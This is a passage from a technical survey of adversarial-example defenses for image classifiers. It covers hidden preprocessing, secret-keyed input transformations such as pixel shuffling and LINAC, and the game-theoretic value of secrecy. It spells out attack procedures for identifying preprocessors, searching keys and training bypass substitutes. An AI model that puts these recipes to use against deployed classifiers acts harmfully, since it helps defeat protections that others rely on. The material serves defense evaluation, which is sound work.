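An attacker who knew the weights and used PGD reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. If we treat the weights as the key, these figures give rough estimates of the quantities in the game for keyed classifiers. Among images that PubDef classifies correctly without an attack, the attacker succeeds about 8% of the time by transfer from public models, about 91% with 1,000 queries, and always with the weights. Hiding the weights therefore lowers the success rate by about 92 percentage points for an attacker who can only transfer, and by about 9 for one who can also query. Sitawarin and colleagues protected against queries by adding random noise to each one. With the noise, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries, but its accuracy on ordinary images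 fell to 88.9%.

The PubDef paper acknowledges three limits. The defense is suitable only where the weights can stay secret, which rules out models shipped to users, because attackers have reverse-engineered such models before. It covers only attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. And a determined, well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps on data labelled by the target itself.

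The private surrogate is the most worrying of these, given the MagNet case. PubDef's recipe and the models it trains against are public, so an attacker with suitable data could train a separate PubDef and attack that, as Carlini and Wagner did with their own autoencoders. None of the 264 attacks does this, because the threat model excludes an attacker who can train models. Leaving out the group of source models hardened against corruption lowered PubDef's accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, so a surrogate unlike any of the public groups might do much better than the 264 attacks did.

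If the weights leak, the leaked model in effect becomes another public model, and the defender could add it to the sources and train again. Based on estimates from Sitawarin and colleagues, another 50-epoch run takes about as long as ten epochs of adversarial training, plus the time to compute attacks on the new source. PubDef's weights are therefore quicker to replace than most, provided the defender notices the leak.

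## Does it help to hide the preprocessing, or the fact that there is a defense?

A deployed classifier usually crops or shrinks an image, rounds its pixel values or compresses it before passing it to the model. Operators do this for ordinary engineering reasons, but it can also hinder attackers who do not know the details. Some defenders rely on attackers knowing even less. They add a filter or a detector and report how it performs against attackers who do not suspect that it exists.

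### Why an unknown preprocessor wastes queries

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much ordinary preprocessing hinders an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Their target was a standard ImageNet classifier that takes 224 × 224-pixel images. The attacker had 5,000 queries per image to find the smallest change that caused an error. Distance was measured as in the attack on MagNet. With no preprocessing, the best attack, HopSkipJump, needed an average change of 3.6. When the service first shrank a 1024 × 1024 image to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels, the same attack needed 25.5, about seven times as much.

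HopSkipJump works from an image x on the decision boundary. The attacker takes a small step α in each of B random directions u_b, asks for the label each time, and averages:

g = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the target's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, so g points toward the region where the target errs. A preprocessor t makes this estimate less accurate because it turns many different images into the same one. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, a crude way to shrink an image, keeps only about one pixel in 21. Most of each random direction then consists of changes to pixels that never reach the model, but the attacker still adds them to the image. A change spread evenly over the full image is 1024/224, or about 4.6, times as long as the part that reaches the model. The measured distance rose by the same factor, from 3.6 to 16.5.

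If the service rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels, neighbouring levels are 17 brightness steps apart. Many of an attacker's small changes then disappear in the rounding, and the returned label gives the attacker no new information.

However, the sevenfold figure overstates the protection from shrinking, because the larger image has 21 times as many pixels over which to spread the change. A distance of 3.6 on the small image is a root mean square change of about 2.4 brightness steps per value. On the large image, a distance of 16.5 is also about 2.4 steps, and 25.5 is about 3.7. The uninformed attacker's image would therefore look little worse than before. Compression that leaves the size unchanged is a more serious obstacle. With JPEG at quality 60, the distance was 9.2, or about six steps per value.

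### Finding out what the preprocessor is

An attacker can identify the preprocessor by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Find two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel value but receive different labels. Starting from any two images with different labels, the attacker gets there by repeated halving, in about 40 queries.
2. Guess a preprocessor, and alter both images in many places, choosing only alterations that the guessed preprocessor would erase.
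3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, the model sees exactly what it saw before, and both labels stay the same.
4. If the guess is wrong, the alterations reach the model. Because both images lie so close to the boundary, at least one label will probably change. Repeat the test until a wrong guess would have less than a 1% chance of surviving, then go on to the next guess.

Suppose the attacker guesses that the service keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, and scribbles on the border outside that area. If the service keeps that area or a smaller one, such as 200 × 200 pixels, the labels stay the same because the scribbles are cropped out. The labels change only if the service keeps more than the attacker guessed. Each test shows whether to guess larger or smaller, so the attacker can halve the range of possible sizes every time.

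On models hosted on Hugging Face, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average. Identifying the quality of a JPEG compression took 70, and identifying an arbitrary resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels took 632. Identifying the resizing took only 49 when the attacker considered just the seven sizes and two interpolation methods in common use. The attacker needs to identify the preprocessing only once and can then attack any number of images, using thousands of queries for each.

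Fourteen options amount to less than four bits, which fits Shannon's view of a hidden design as a very short key. An attacker can clearly extract the secret, and the defender can't easily replace it, because the model expects a certain input size and few other settings suit it. The attack works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses. Keyed transformations are meant to make that list too long to search by using a long random key.

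### Attacking through a known preprocessor

Once the attacker knows about a crop or a resizing, avoiding it is simple. An image that already measures 224 × 224 passes through the shrinking step unchanged, so the attacker shrinks the original at home, runs any query attack on the small version, and then looks for the full-size image closest to the original that shrinks to the result. For resizing, this last step has an exact solution. If the matrix M describes the shrinking, x is the original and s' is the small adversarial image, the answer is

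x' = x + M⁺(s' − Mx),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the smallest full-size change that has the required effect. For nearest-neighbour interpolation, it simply copies the changes onto the pixels that the service keeps. For a crop, the attacker pastes the original border back on.

Rounding and JPEG compression require a different approach because the attacker cannot search freely among images that are already rounded. The attacker submits t(x + α·u_b) instead of x + α·u_b, and averages the differences between t(x + α·u_b) and t(x) instead of the directions u_b. The estimate then concentrates on changes that survive the preprocessing. The attacker uses the derivative of t, or a smooth approximation to it, to convert this estimate into changes to the original image.

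| Preprocessing | Change needed, preprocessor unknown | Change needed, preprocessor known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

These are averages for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counts as success. When the attacker knew about the preprocessing, rounding and JPEG made the classifier easier to fool than it was with no preprocessing. With resizing, the weakest informed attack did better than the strongest uninformed one. More queries did not close the gap between uninformed and informed attackers. In a test of another attack, the uninformed attacker's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, well short of what an informed attacker achieved.

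Knowing the preprocessing helps an attacker less against some other pipelines. Against one neural-network compression method, it reduced the required change only from 25.1 to 15.8. When the service resized and cropped images, then rounded pixel values to the usual 256 levels, it reduced the change needed to produce a particular wrong label from 122.4 to 97.9.

Attackers can also exploit the resizing by building a large image that turns into a different picture when the service shrinks it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combines this trick with a label-only attack on the model and reports that most defenses against the scaling trick fail when the attacker targets the whole pipeline.

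### The attacker who does not suspect a defense

Defenders have also proposed preprocessing as a deliberate protection. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) recommends JPEG compression, which discards detail that people do not notice and may discard adversarial changes along with it. Such filters look effective against attackers who did not plan for them. In *MissClick* (2026), which describes attacks on models that decide where to click on a screenshot, JPEG compression or a slight blur cut one attack's success rate from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The paper adds that this does not establish robustness against an attacker who accounts for the filter when optimizing the attack.

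Carlini and Wagner's earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), suggests what such an attacker could do. They tested a defense that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block. It stopped 80% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. They then treated the blur as another layer of the network, F'(x) = F(blur(x)), and attacked F'. The adversarial examples they found needed no larger changes than before.

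The blur was one of ten defenses in that study, most of them detectors that try to recognize adversarial examples and reject them. Carlini and Wagner tested each defense against up to three attackers: one who did not know the defense existed (the "zero-knowledge" attacker), one who knew the type of defense but not its parameters, and one who knew everything. They included the zero-knowledge attacker because it is the weakest, so a defense that fails against it will also fail against the other two. Even against this attacker, six of the ten defenses were much less effective than their designers believed. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and only while also rejecting 28% of normal images.

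Defenses that worked against an unsuspecting attacker usually failed once the attacker knew about them. One defense retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the unsuspecting attacker's examples. An attacker with full knowledge of the defense succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than on an unprotected model. An attacker who knew the type of defense but had to train a separate copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time. So most of the protection came from the attacker not knowing that the defense existed, and very little came from keeping its parameters secret.

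The best of the ten defenses runs the network many times with random parts switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of the examples from an attacker who didn't know about the defense. An attacker who knew about it still succeeded 98% of the time. This attacker's changes to the images were about five times larger, but people still could not see them in the CIFAR-10 images.

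The zero-knowledge test was useful for eliminating bad defenses, but other researchers could cite it as a precedent for testing only against attackers who don't know there is a defense. In their 2019 evaluation guide, Carlini and colleagues write that there is no justification for studying the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner used it in their 2017 paper only to show that some defenses failed even against this attacker. According to the guide, they regret not making this explicit and discourage citing the paper in support of the zero-knowledge threat model.

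The existence of a defense is also a poor secret by the two tests from cryptography. A detector reveals that it exists the first time it rejects an image. After that, the defender can replace the secret only by building a different defense.

### Hiding whether the model is defended

A more plausible attacker knows that defenses exist but not whether the target has one. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ask whether a defender gains by keeping secret whether the model is defended. They consider only transfer attacks in which the attacker has a single submission and must choose between an ordinary surrogate model and one hardened against adversarial examples.

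They ran nine transfer attacks, using 18 models as surrogates and 163 others as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, and for each dataset they used the least robust, the median and the most robust of these as surrogates. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine attacks, with the median model as the defended surrogate.

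| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers do better on average when their surrogate and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Against undefended targets, an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 49.20 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, and by 25.05 points more on ImageNet. Against defended targets, even the worst defended surrogate did better than the undefended ones, but only by 4.61 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.71 points on ImageNet. The defended surrogate's robustness made little difference.

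*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) confirmed half of this pattern. Robust surrogates worked better against robust ImageNet models, by 6.49 points on average. When an attack that combines several surrogates with queries used robust surrogates, its success rate against the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

The other half may depend on the size of the permitted change. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) allowed changes of up to 16/255 on ImageNet, four times the limit that Fenaux and colleagues used. Attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates reduced accuracy to 13.2% on adversarially trained targets and 26.6% on ordinary ones. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates reduced it only to 48.1% and 32.9%, respectively. An adversarially trained surrogate is the better choice against both types of target in that setting, so the defender gains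 nothing by hiding the type. The two studies also used different attacks and models, so the larger limit may not fully explain the difference.

### What the secret is worth

Fenaux and colleagues measure how much secrecy helps the defender by comparing two games. In both, the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate, which the defender tries to minimize. In the Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and may choose at random with suitable probabilities. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the Stackelberg game, the defender first commits openly to a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker then picks the best response. The difference between the attacker's payoffs in the two games is how much the defender loses by being open.

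For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest of the nine attacks, the payoffs on ImageNet were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

A defender who has to commit openly chooses the defended model, and the attacker answers with a defended surrogate for a payoff of 36.41. With secrecy, the defender can do slightly better by using the undefended model with a probability q that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

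58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 0.2153 and a payoff of 36.07. Secrecy therefore saves the defender 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the defended model was the better choice against either surrogate, so the defender always used it and gained nothing from secrecy.

Across the nine attacks and two datasets, openness hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, as a real attacker would, openness hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, and take their result as a sign of a more general trade-off.

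Fenaux and colleagues' own figures suggest a different emphasis, because most of the attacker's gain comes from knowing that such defenses exist, which is public knowledge. An attacker who considers using a defended surrogate, instead of always using an undefended one, gains 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. Learning for certain whether the target is defended then adds at most 0.18 points. Fenaux and colleagues are right that researchers who tested transfer attacks only with undefended surrogates had badly underestimated those attacks.

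Secrecy is also a poor substitute for a defense. On CIFAR-10, a defended model had an average error rate of 21.3% against attackers who used the right kind of surrogate, compared with 26.8% for an undefended model against attackers who used the wrong kind. On these averages, a defender who discloses the defense's existence is better off than one who has no defense and hides that fact perfectly. On ImageNet, the two error rates are almost equal.

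Even the small gain in the Nash game does not require a secret policy. The Stackelberg defender loses because the rules make it commit to a definite choice. If it could instead announce that it will pick the undefended model at random with probability 21.53%, and hide only the result of the draw, the attacker would get 36.07 with either surrogate, as in the Nash game. This would satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, since the method is public and only a random value is secret.

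That value is a single bit, though, and an attacker who can query the target can learn it quickly. On CIFAR-10, images computed with VNI-FGSM on an undefended surrogate fooled undefended targets 85.6% of the time and defended ones 15.7% of the time. If a particular target behaves like the average, an attacker who submits five such images and uses the majority result will identify whether it is defended about 97% of the time. On ImageNet, where the rates are closer together, reaching 95% would take about 30 images. Drawing a new model for every query would prevent this, but the defender would then be relying on continual switching rather than a hidden fact.

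Fenaux and colleagues leave out attackers who query the target because they think a service can largely stop them by rate-limiting queries. But a limit tight enough to protect this bit would have to stop an attacker after a handful of images. An attacker could also ignore the bit and submit two versions of the same image, one made with each kind of surrogate, so that one of them matches the target's type.

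An attacker limited to one submission could try to compute a single image that fools both kinds of surrogate, much as Carlini and Wagner did with 32 copies of MagNet's autoencoder. Fenaux and colleagues report no such attack, so its success rate is unknown. In the ImageNet game for VNI-FGSM, secrecy has value only because the defended surrogate does slightly worse against undefended targets (34.84) than against defended ones (36.41). A combined attack that gained only 1.57 points against undefended targets, and lost nothing against defended ones, would reduce the value of secrecy to zero.

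One of the nine attacks, LGV, already comes close to working on both defended and undefended targets from a single surrogate. It trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate before using it, and Fenaux and colleagues believe this may undo some of the hardening. Starting from the median defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, LGV raised the error rate of undefended targets to 91.9%, compared with 98.4% from undefended surrogates. It also raised the error rate of defended targets from 12.3% to 18.7%, more than any of the nine attacks achieved from an undefended surrogate.

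## Can a secret key that scrambles the input stop attacks?

In a keyed transformation, unlike a hidden crop or compression setting, a random key selects the preprocessing from an enormous, publicly known family. The defender sets it up in four steps:

1. Draw a secret key k at random.
2. Apply the transformation t_k to every training image.
3. Train a classifier f on the transformed images with their usual labels.
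4. When a new image x arrives, return f(t_k(x)).

The classifier learns to classify only inputs scrambled with this key. To run PGD on the system, an attacker has to know how a small change to x alters the scrambled input t_k(x), and that depends on the key.

### Scrambling the whole image

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposed this design as an application of Kerckhoffs's principle. The key selects a permutation that rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the class that the system returns for any input, but cannot see the key or anything computed inside the system.

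The tests used 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar benchmark with small grey pictures of clothing. On digits, gradient attacks caused error rates of 92% to 100% in an ordinary classifier and 9% to 18% in the keyed one. On clothing, error rates under attack were 61% to 100% without the key and 12% to 28% with it. With one of the architectures, the permutation also raised the error rate on unattacked images, from 1.0% to 3.0% for digits and from 7.5% to 11.5% for clothing.

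Permuting the pixels reduces accuracy much more on photographs, because image classifiers rely on neighbouring pixels and the permutation scatters them. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) reports that a classifier using a whole-image permutation correctly classified only 65.16% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images and 9.99% of unattacked ImageNet images.

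The tests also didn't cover everything the threat model allowed. Taran and colleagues let their attacker see the system's outputs, but both attacks they ran rely on gradients and don't use those outputs. They left gradient-free attacks to future work.

The same group published that work in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* (2020). The new defense uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. A key flips the signs of some of the finer waves, and the system converts the result back into an image. Several channels do this in parallel, each with its own key and classifier, and the system adds their scores. Another key can be used to select which channels count. Adding channels raised accuracy, and under attack the system did about as well as an undefended classifier does on ordinary images.

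These results give little evidence about whether the keys work, however. In one test, the attacker computed adversarial images on an undefended classifier with the attack's confidence set to zero, the same easily defended setting as in the MagNet experiments. The images mostly failed even against a second undefended classifier that differed only in its random starting weights. In another test, the attacker queried the system directly but could change only one, three or five pixels. The defense begins with a filter that replaces single pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, so the filter may well have removed such changes before the defense applied any key.

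The sign flips are almost invisible to a person, which suggests that the channels still have a lot in common. *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* assumes that an attacker cannot find one change that fools all the classifiers at once. Carlini and Wagner found such a change with their 32 copies of MagNet's autoencoder.

A key can also determine which features a detector leaves out. In image forensics, where detectors look for signs of editing in a picture, Chen, Barni and colleagues proposed in 2019 to train the detector on a secret random subset of the available features. If a detector used 50 of 600 features, there would be about 2^244 possible subsets. Keeping the subset secret could stop an attacker who changes a handful of features and hopes the detector uses them. It would be less effective against one who shifts most of the 600 slightly in the right direction, since almost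 any subset would then contain shifted features.

### Scrambling within small blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya wanted to keep the accuracy that a whole-image permutation loses. They divide the image into blocks of M × M pixels, leave the blocks in place, and scramble the values inside each block in the same way. A 4 × 4 block of a colour image has 48 values. They offer three ways to scramble them:

- Pixel shuffling puts the 48 values in a new order.
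- Bit flipping replaces half of the values by their negatives, so that v becomes 255 − v. The key decides which half.
- FFX encryption also changes half of the values, but uses a password-based cipher that turns each of the 256 brightness levels into a number from 0 to 999.

The main result came from FFX encryption with 4 × 4 blocks. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 92.30% of ordinary images and 91.48% of images under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 72.18% and 71.43%. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 95.45% of ordinary images, and one trained with a fast form of adversarial training was right on 46.44% under the same attack. If the FFX figures measured true robustness, the method would come close to solving the problem of adversarial examples.

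The attacker in this test had the weights and the algorithm but not the secret key, so they ran PGD with a key of their own. PGD therefore computed changes for a scrambling the classifier wasn't trained on. On the real system, such changes act much like random noise, which classifiers tolerate fairly well. The attack lowered accuracy by only 0.82 percentage points, but the test doesn't show whether a different attack could do better without the key.

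### Why a large key space proves little

Pixel shuffling with 4 × 4 blocks has 48! possible orders, because any of the 48 values can go first, any of the remaining 47 second, and so on. That is about 1.2 × 10^61, or 2^203, which is too many to try and far more than the 2^128 keys of a common encryption standard.

The other two methods have fewer keys. Choosing which 24 of 48 values to change allows

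48! / (24! · 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 ≈ 2^45

patterns. With 2 × 2 blocks, which AprilPyone and Kiya also tested, a block has 12 values and there are only 924 patterns. An attacker with the weights could try every one in minutes.

AprilPyone and Kiya considered attackers who search for the key. One attacker tries up to 20,000 random keys on a single image and stops at the first one that lets the classifier label the image correctly. With ten classes, a useless key will often pass this test by luck, which helps explain why attacks computed with such keys succeeded less than 4% of the time. Judging each key by the classifier's average accuracy on a batch of images hardly helped.

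A cleverer attacker starts from a random key and improves it. For each pair of positions in the block, the attacker swaps the two key entries and keeps the swap if accuracy on a batch of 128 images goes up. Ten rounds through all 1,128 pairs take 11,280 trials. With the resulting keys, PGD succeeds 77.76% of the time against bit flipping, but only 3.70% against pixel shuffling and 3.27% against FFX encryption.

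About 11,000 trials were enough to defeat a defense with 32 trillion possible keys. The search worked because a classifier usually gets gradually better as the guessed key gets closer to the real one. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit produces output as garbled as a key with every bit wrong, so a searcher never learns whether a guess was close. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the attack needs the model's weights, but their threat model assumes the attacker has them.

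Bit flipping also shows that more keys can go together with less protection. The last column gives the success rate of PGD on CIFAR-10 when the attacker simply uses a key of their own, without any search:

| Block size | Values per block | Possible patterns | PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 12 | 924 | 9.62 |
| 4 × 4 | 48 | about 2^45 | 4.64 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 | about 2^188 | 84.34 |
| 16 × 16 | 768 | about 2^763 | 98.98 |

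With 16 × 16 blocks, an attacker doesn't need the key, because an attack computed with almost any wrong key works. There are too many possible keys to guess the right one, but that doesn't stop this attack.

### What each attacker may see

A designer who keeps the key secret still has to decide what else the attacker gets. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, followed AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model for their own keyed defense, LINAC. Taran's group had made nearly the opposite choice:

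| Defense | Weights of the classifier | Answers under the correct key |
|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Not granted | Visible |
| *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses* | Not granted | Visible |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | Known | Hidden |
| Rusu and colleagues | Known | Hidden |

It is a large assumption that attackers can't see the model's answers under the correct key. AprilPyone and Kiya report low success rates for three query attacks, but the attacker in those tests queries the model through a wrong key. They describe two uses for their defense. In one, an online service asks users to send the key with each image, so an outsider gets only answers under wrong keys. But then every customer holds the key, and Kerckhoffs's principle relies on the key staying secret. In the other, a self-driving car stores the key and applies it to its camera images. Anyone who owns such a car,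 or watches how it reacts to a road sign, sees answers under the correct key.

Conversely, an attacker who sees answers but lacks the weights cannot run the searches above. The attacker has both in the first section's game for keyed classifiers, but none of the designers tested these defenses against such an attacker.

### Training a substitute for the secret step

Before keyed defenses appeared, attackers already had a standard answer to preprocessing that blocks gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2018 as backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. PGD runs the model forward to get an output and then backward to find out how each pixel affects the loss. If the preprocessing t has no useful derivative, as with rounding, the attacker still computes t(x) exactly on the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in s on the backward pass:

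∇_x L(f(t(x)), y) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = t(x).

J_s is the matrix of derivatives of s. Often s(x) = x is good enough, which means ignoring the preprocessing during the backward pass. When Rusu and colleagues used BPDA against two defenses based on JPEG compression, accuracy fell to 0.61% and 2.26%.

A secret key blocks BPDA because the attacker cannot compute t_k(x) on the forward pass. Taran and colleagues had foreseen a related attack, in which the attacker trains a "bypass" to replace the secret step. They thought this would be impossible as long as no outsider saw the secret step's output.

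Rusu and colleagues found a way to train one anyway. Their parametric bypass approximation rests on something the attacker knows without seeing any transformed image: the defender trained f so that f(t_k(x)) gives the correct label y for nearly every training image x. So the attacker can look for any function h that makes f(h(x)) correct on the same images. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the known weights of f.
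2. Put a small trainable function h_ψ in the place of t_k.
3. Adjust the parameters ψ to minimize the average of L(f(h_ψ(x)), y) over the training data.
4. Run PGD on f(h_ψ(x)), which has ordinary gradients, and submit the resulting images to the real system.

The attack on pixel shuffling used a linear function that acts within each block. For 4 × 4 blocks, this means multiplying the 48 values of each block by a 48 × 48 matrix. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the block unchanged. Every permutation can be written as a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column, so the candidates include the secret permutation. The attacker can therefore adjust 2,304 numbers by gradient descent instead of searching through 48! orders.

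For example, suppose a block has two values and the key swaps them. The classifier computes 3z_1 − z_2 from the scrambled block z. A positive result means class A and a negative result means class B. The training data contain the blocks (0, 1), labelled A, and (1, 0), labelled B. When the matrix is the identity, their scores are −1 and 3, so both are misclassified. The attacker changes the matrix in the direction that raises the first score and lowers the second. After two steps of size 1/4, its rows are (−0.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the scores are 4 and −2, so both blocks are classified correctly.

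This matrix is not the swap, so the attacker still hasn't found the key. But in the substitute, the score changes by −2 per unit of the first value and by 4 per unit of the second, compared with −1 and 3 in the real system. PGD uses only the signs, which match, so the attacker changes both values exactly as someone with the key would.

Rusu and colleagues trained their own pixel-shuffling classifier, which correctly labeled about 97% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The bypass attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. They followed AprilPyone and Kiya's rules, under which the attacker knows the model's weights but has neither the key nor any answers the model gives with it, so this counts as a break by the standard of Carlini and colleagues. Even without the bypass, accuracy fell to 21.17% when they ignored the key and computed attacks on an adversarially trained public model.

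AprilPyone and Kiya argued that their key meets both tests for a legitimate secret, because the defender can replace it by retraining and nobody can extract it from the model. The exact key may still be impossible to extract, but an attacker can use the model's weights to find a substitute that works as well.

The bypass attack did not cover FFX encryption. No matrix can reproduce its lookup table, but an attacker should be able to train the table using the same method. The table would have 256 entries for each of 48 positions, or 12,288 numbers in total, which is few by the standards of machine learning.

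### LINAC, a scrambling that is harder to imitate

Rusu and colleagues designed LINAC to make the secret step much more complicated than a permutation. It trains a small neural network for every image that it has to classify:

1. The key fixes the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers that takes a pixel's position and outputs a colour.
2. The defender trains this network to reproduce the one image, using 32 pixels at a time in an order that the key also fixes. Training stops after ten passes through the image, or 320 steps, when the copy is still imperfect.
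3. The defender runs the trained network at each position and records the 256 outputs of its middle hidden layer. These replace the pixel's three colour values.

The classifier, trained on these 256-channel images, correctly classified 93.08% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The transformation takes about as much computing as the large classifier that follows it, so the defense roughly doubles the computing needed for each answer. The imperfect copy matters, because when Rusu and colleagues trained the small network for 100 passes and used its final colours instead of the middle layer, BPDA succeeded and eliminated the robustness.

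The key is a 64-bit number that seeds a random number generator. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys and measured the classifier's accuracy with each on 100 images. The average was about 30% and the best key reached 57%, so wrong keys beat the 10% expected from guessing the class but can't replace the right key. At a million keys per second, trying all 2^64 would take more than half a million years. This assumes the key is random, but in the experiments they took it from another generator seeded with 42, a common default that an attacker would try early.

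They then attacked LINAC in several other ways. The table gives its accuracy when no value changes by more than 8/255 (the L∞ limit) and when the square root of the summed squared changes is at most 0.5 (the L2 limit). The classifier counts as fooled on an image if any of four attack algorithms succeeds.

| Model on which the attacker computes the images | Accuracy, L∞ (%) | Accuracy, L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
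| Ordinary classifier | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with the attacker's own keys | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Public model, adversarially trained against L∞ changes | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Ten classifiers with a simplified LINAC, using BPDA | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| Public model, adversarially trained against L2 changes | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All 23 of these models | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| LINAC's own weights with a trained bypass | 35.32 | 61.23 |

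LINAC withstands the kind of attack that broke MagNet. Attackers who trained their own copies of the defense did poorly, which suggests that classifiers with different keys differ. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) found a similar result with pixel shuffling on ImageNet, where attacks computed on a surrogate with a guessed key did worse than attacks computed on the public model the defender had started from.

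But a surrogate with another key was a bad choice. A single public model that does not use LINAC lowered accuracy to 39.20%. With PGD alone, this model and the bypass attack did equally well under the L∞ limit, leaving accuracy at 44.06% and 44.05%. An attacker who tested LINAC only with copies of LINAC would have thought it about twice as robust as it is.

The bypass attack worked less well against LINAC than against pixel shuffling. The substitute was a single layer that processes 3 × 3 pixels at a time. The classifier combined with this layer was right on 95.35% of ordinary images, more than with LINAC itself, but PGD reduced the combination's accuracy to 0%. The classifier's weights are therefore not robust by themselves, and any protection LINAC offers comes from the secret step. Rusu and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries and found that the combination's were smoother than LINAC's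 and often in different places. Many images that fooled the combination therefore did not fool the real system. With a better substitute, more images might fool both.

They claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it is robust. That seems right, because 35.32% is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack and is already low. In early 2024, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench kept nothing secret and correctly classified 93.27% of ordinary images, about the same as LINAC, and 71.07% under AutoAttack with the same L∞ limit. LINAC's figures also depend on hiding the system's answers from the attacker. Square Attack was among the four algorithms tested, but it could query only the attacker's own models.

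### Keyed vision transformers under query attack

In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) tested pixel shuffling against an attacker who can see the model's answers. They used a vision transformer, a type of network that first cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The patches are 16 × 16 pixels, and the key shuffles the 768 values within each patch, which allows 768! orders, or about 2^6259. The attacks in the table are Square Attack, all of AutoAttack, and a version of PGD run without the key, all with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value.

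| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | No attack | Gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.03 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| One keyed model | 97.69 | 93.78 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Average of four keyed models | 98.27 | 98.24 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Average of three or four, chosen at random | 98.20 | 98.22 | 76.50 | 76.29 |

When the model uses one key, the attacker wins the game for keyed classifiers about 4% of the time with the gradient attack and more than 99% of the time with Square Attack, counting only images that the model gets right without an attack. Square Attack uses only the scores the model returns for its queries, so it doesn't need the key. It did just as well against the model without a key.

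The structure of a vision transformer makes this result easy to understand. The network first flattens each patch into a vector b and multiplies it by a matrix E of trained weights. If the key shuffles the patch, the vector becomes Pb, where P is a permutation matrix. A network whose first matrix is E·Pᵀ then computes

E·Pᵀ·P·b = E·b,

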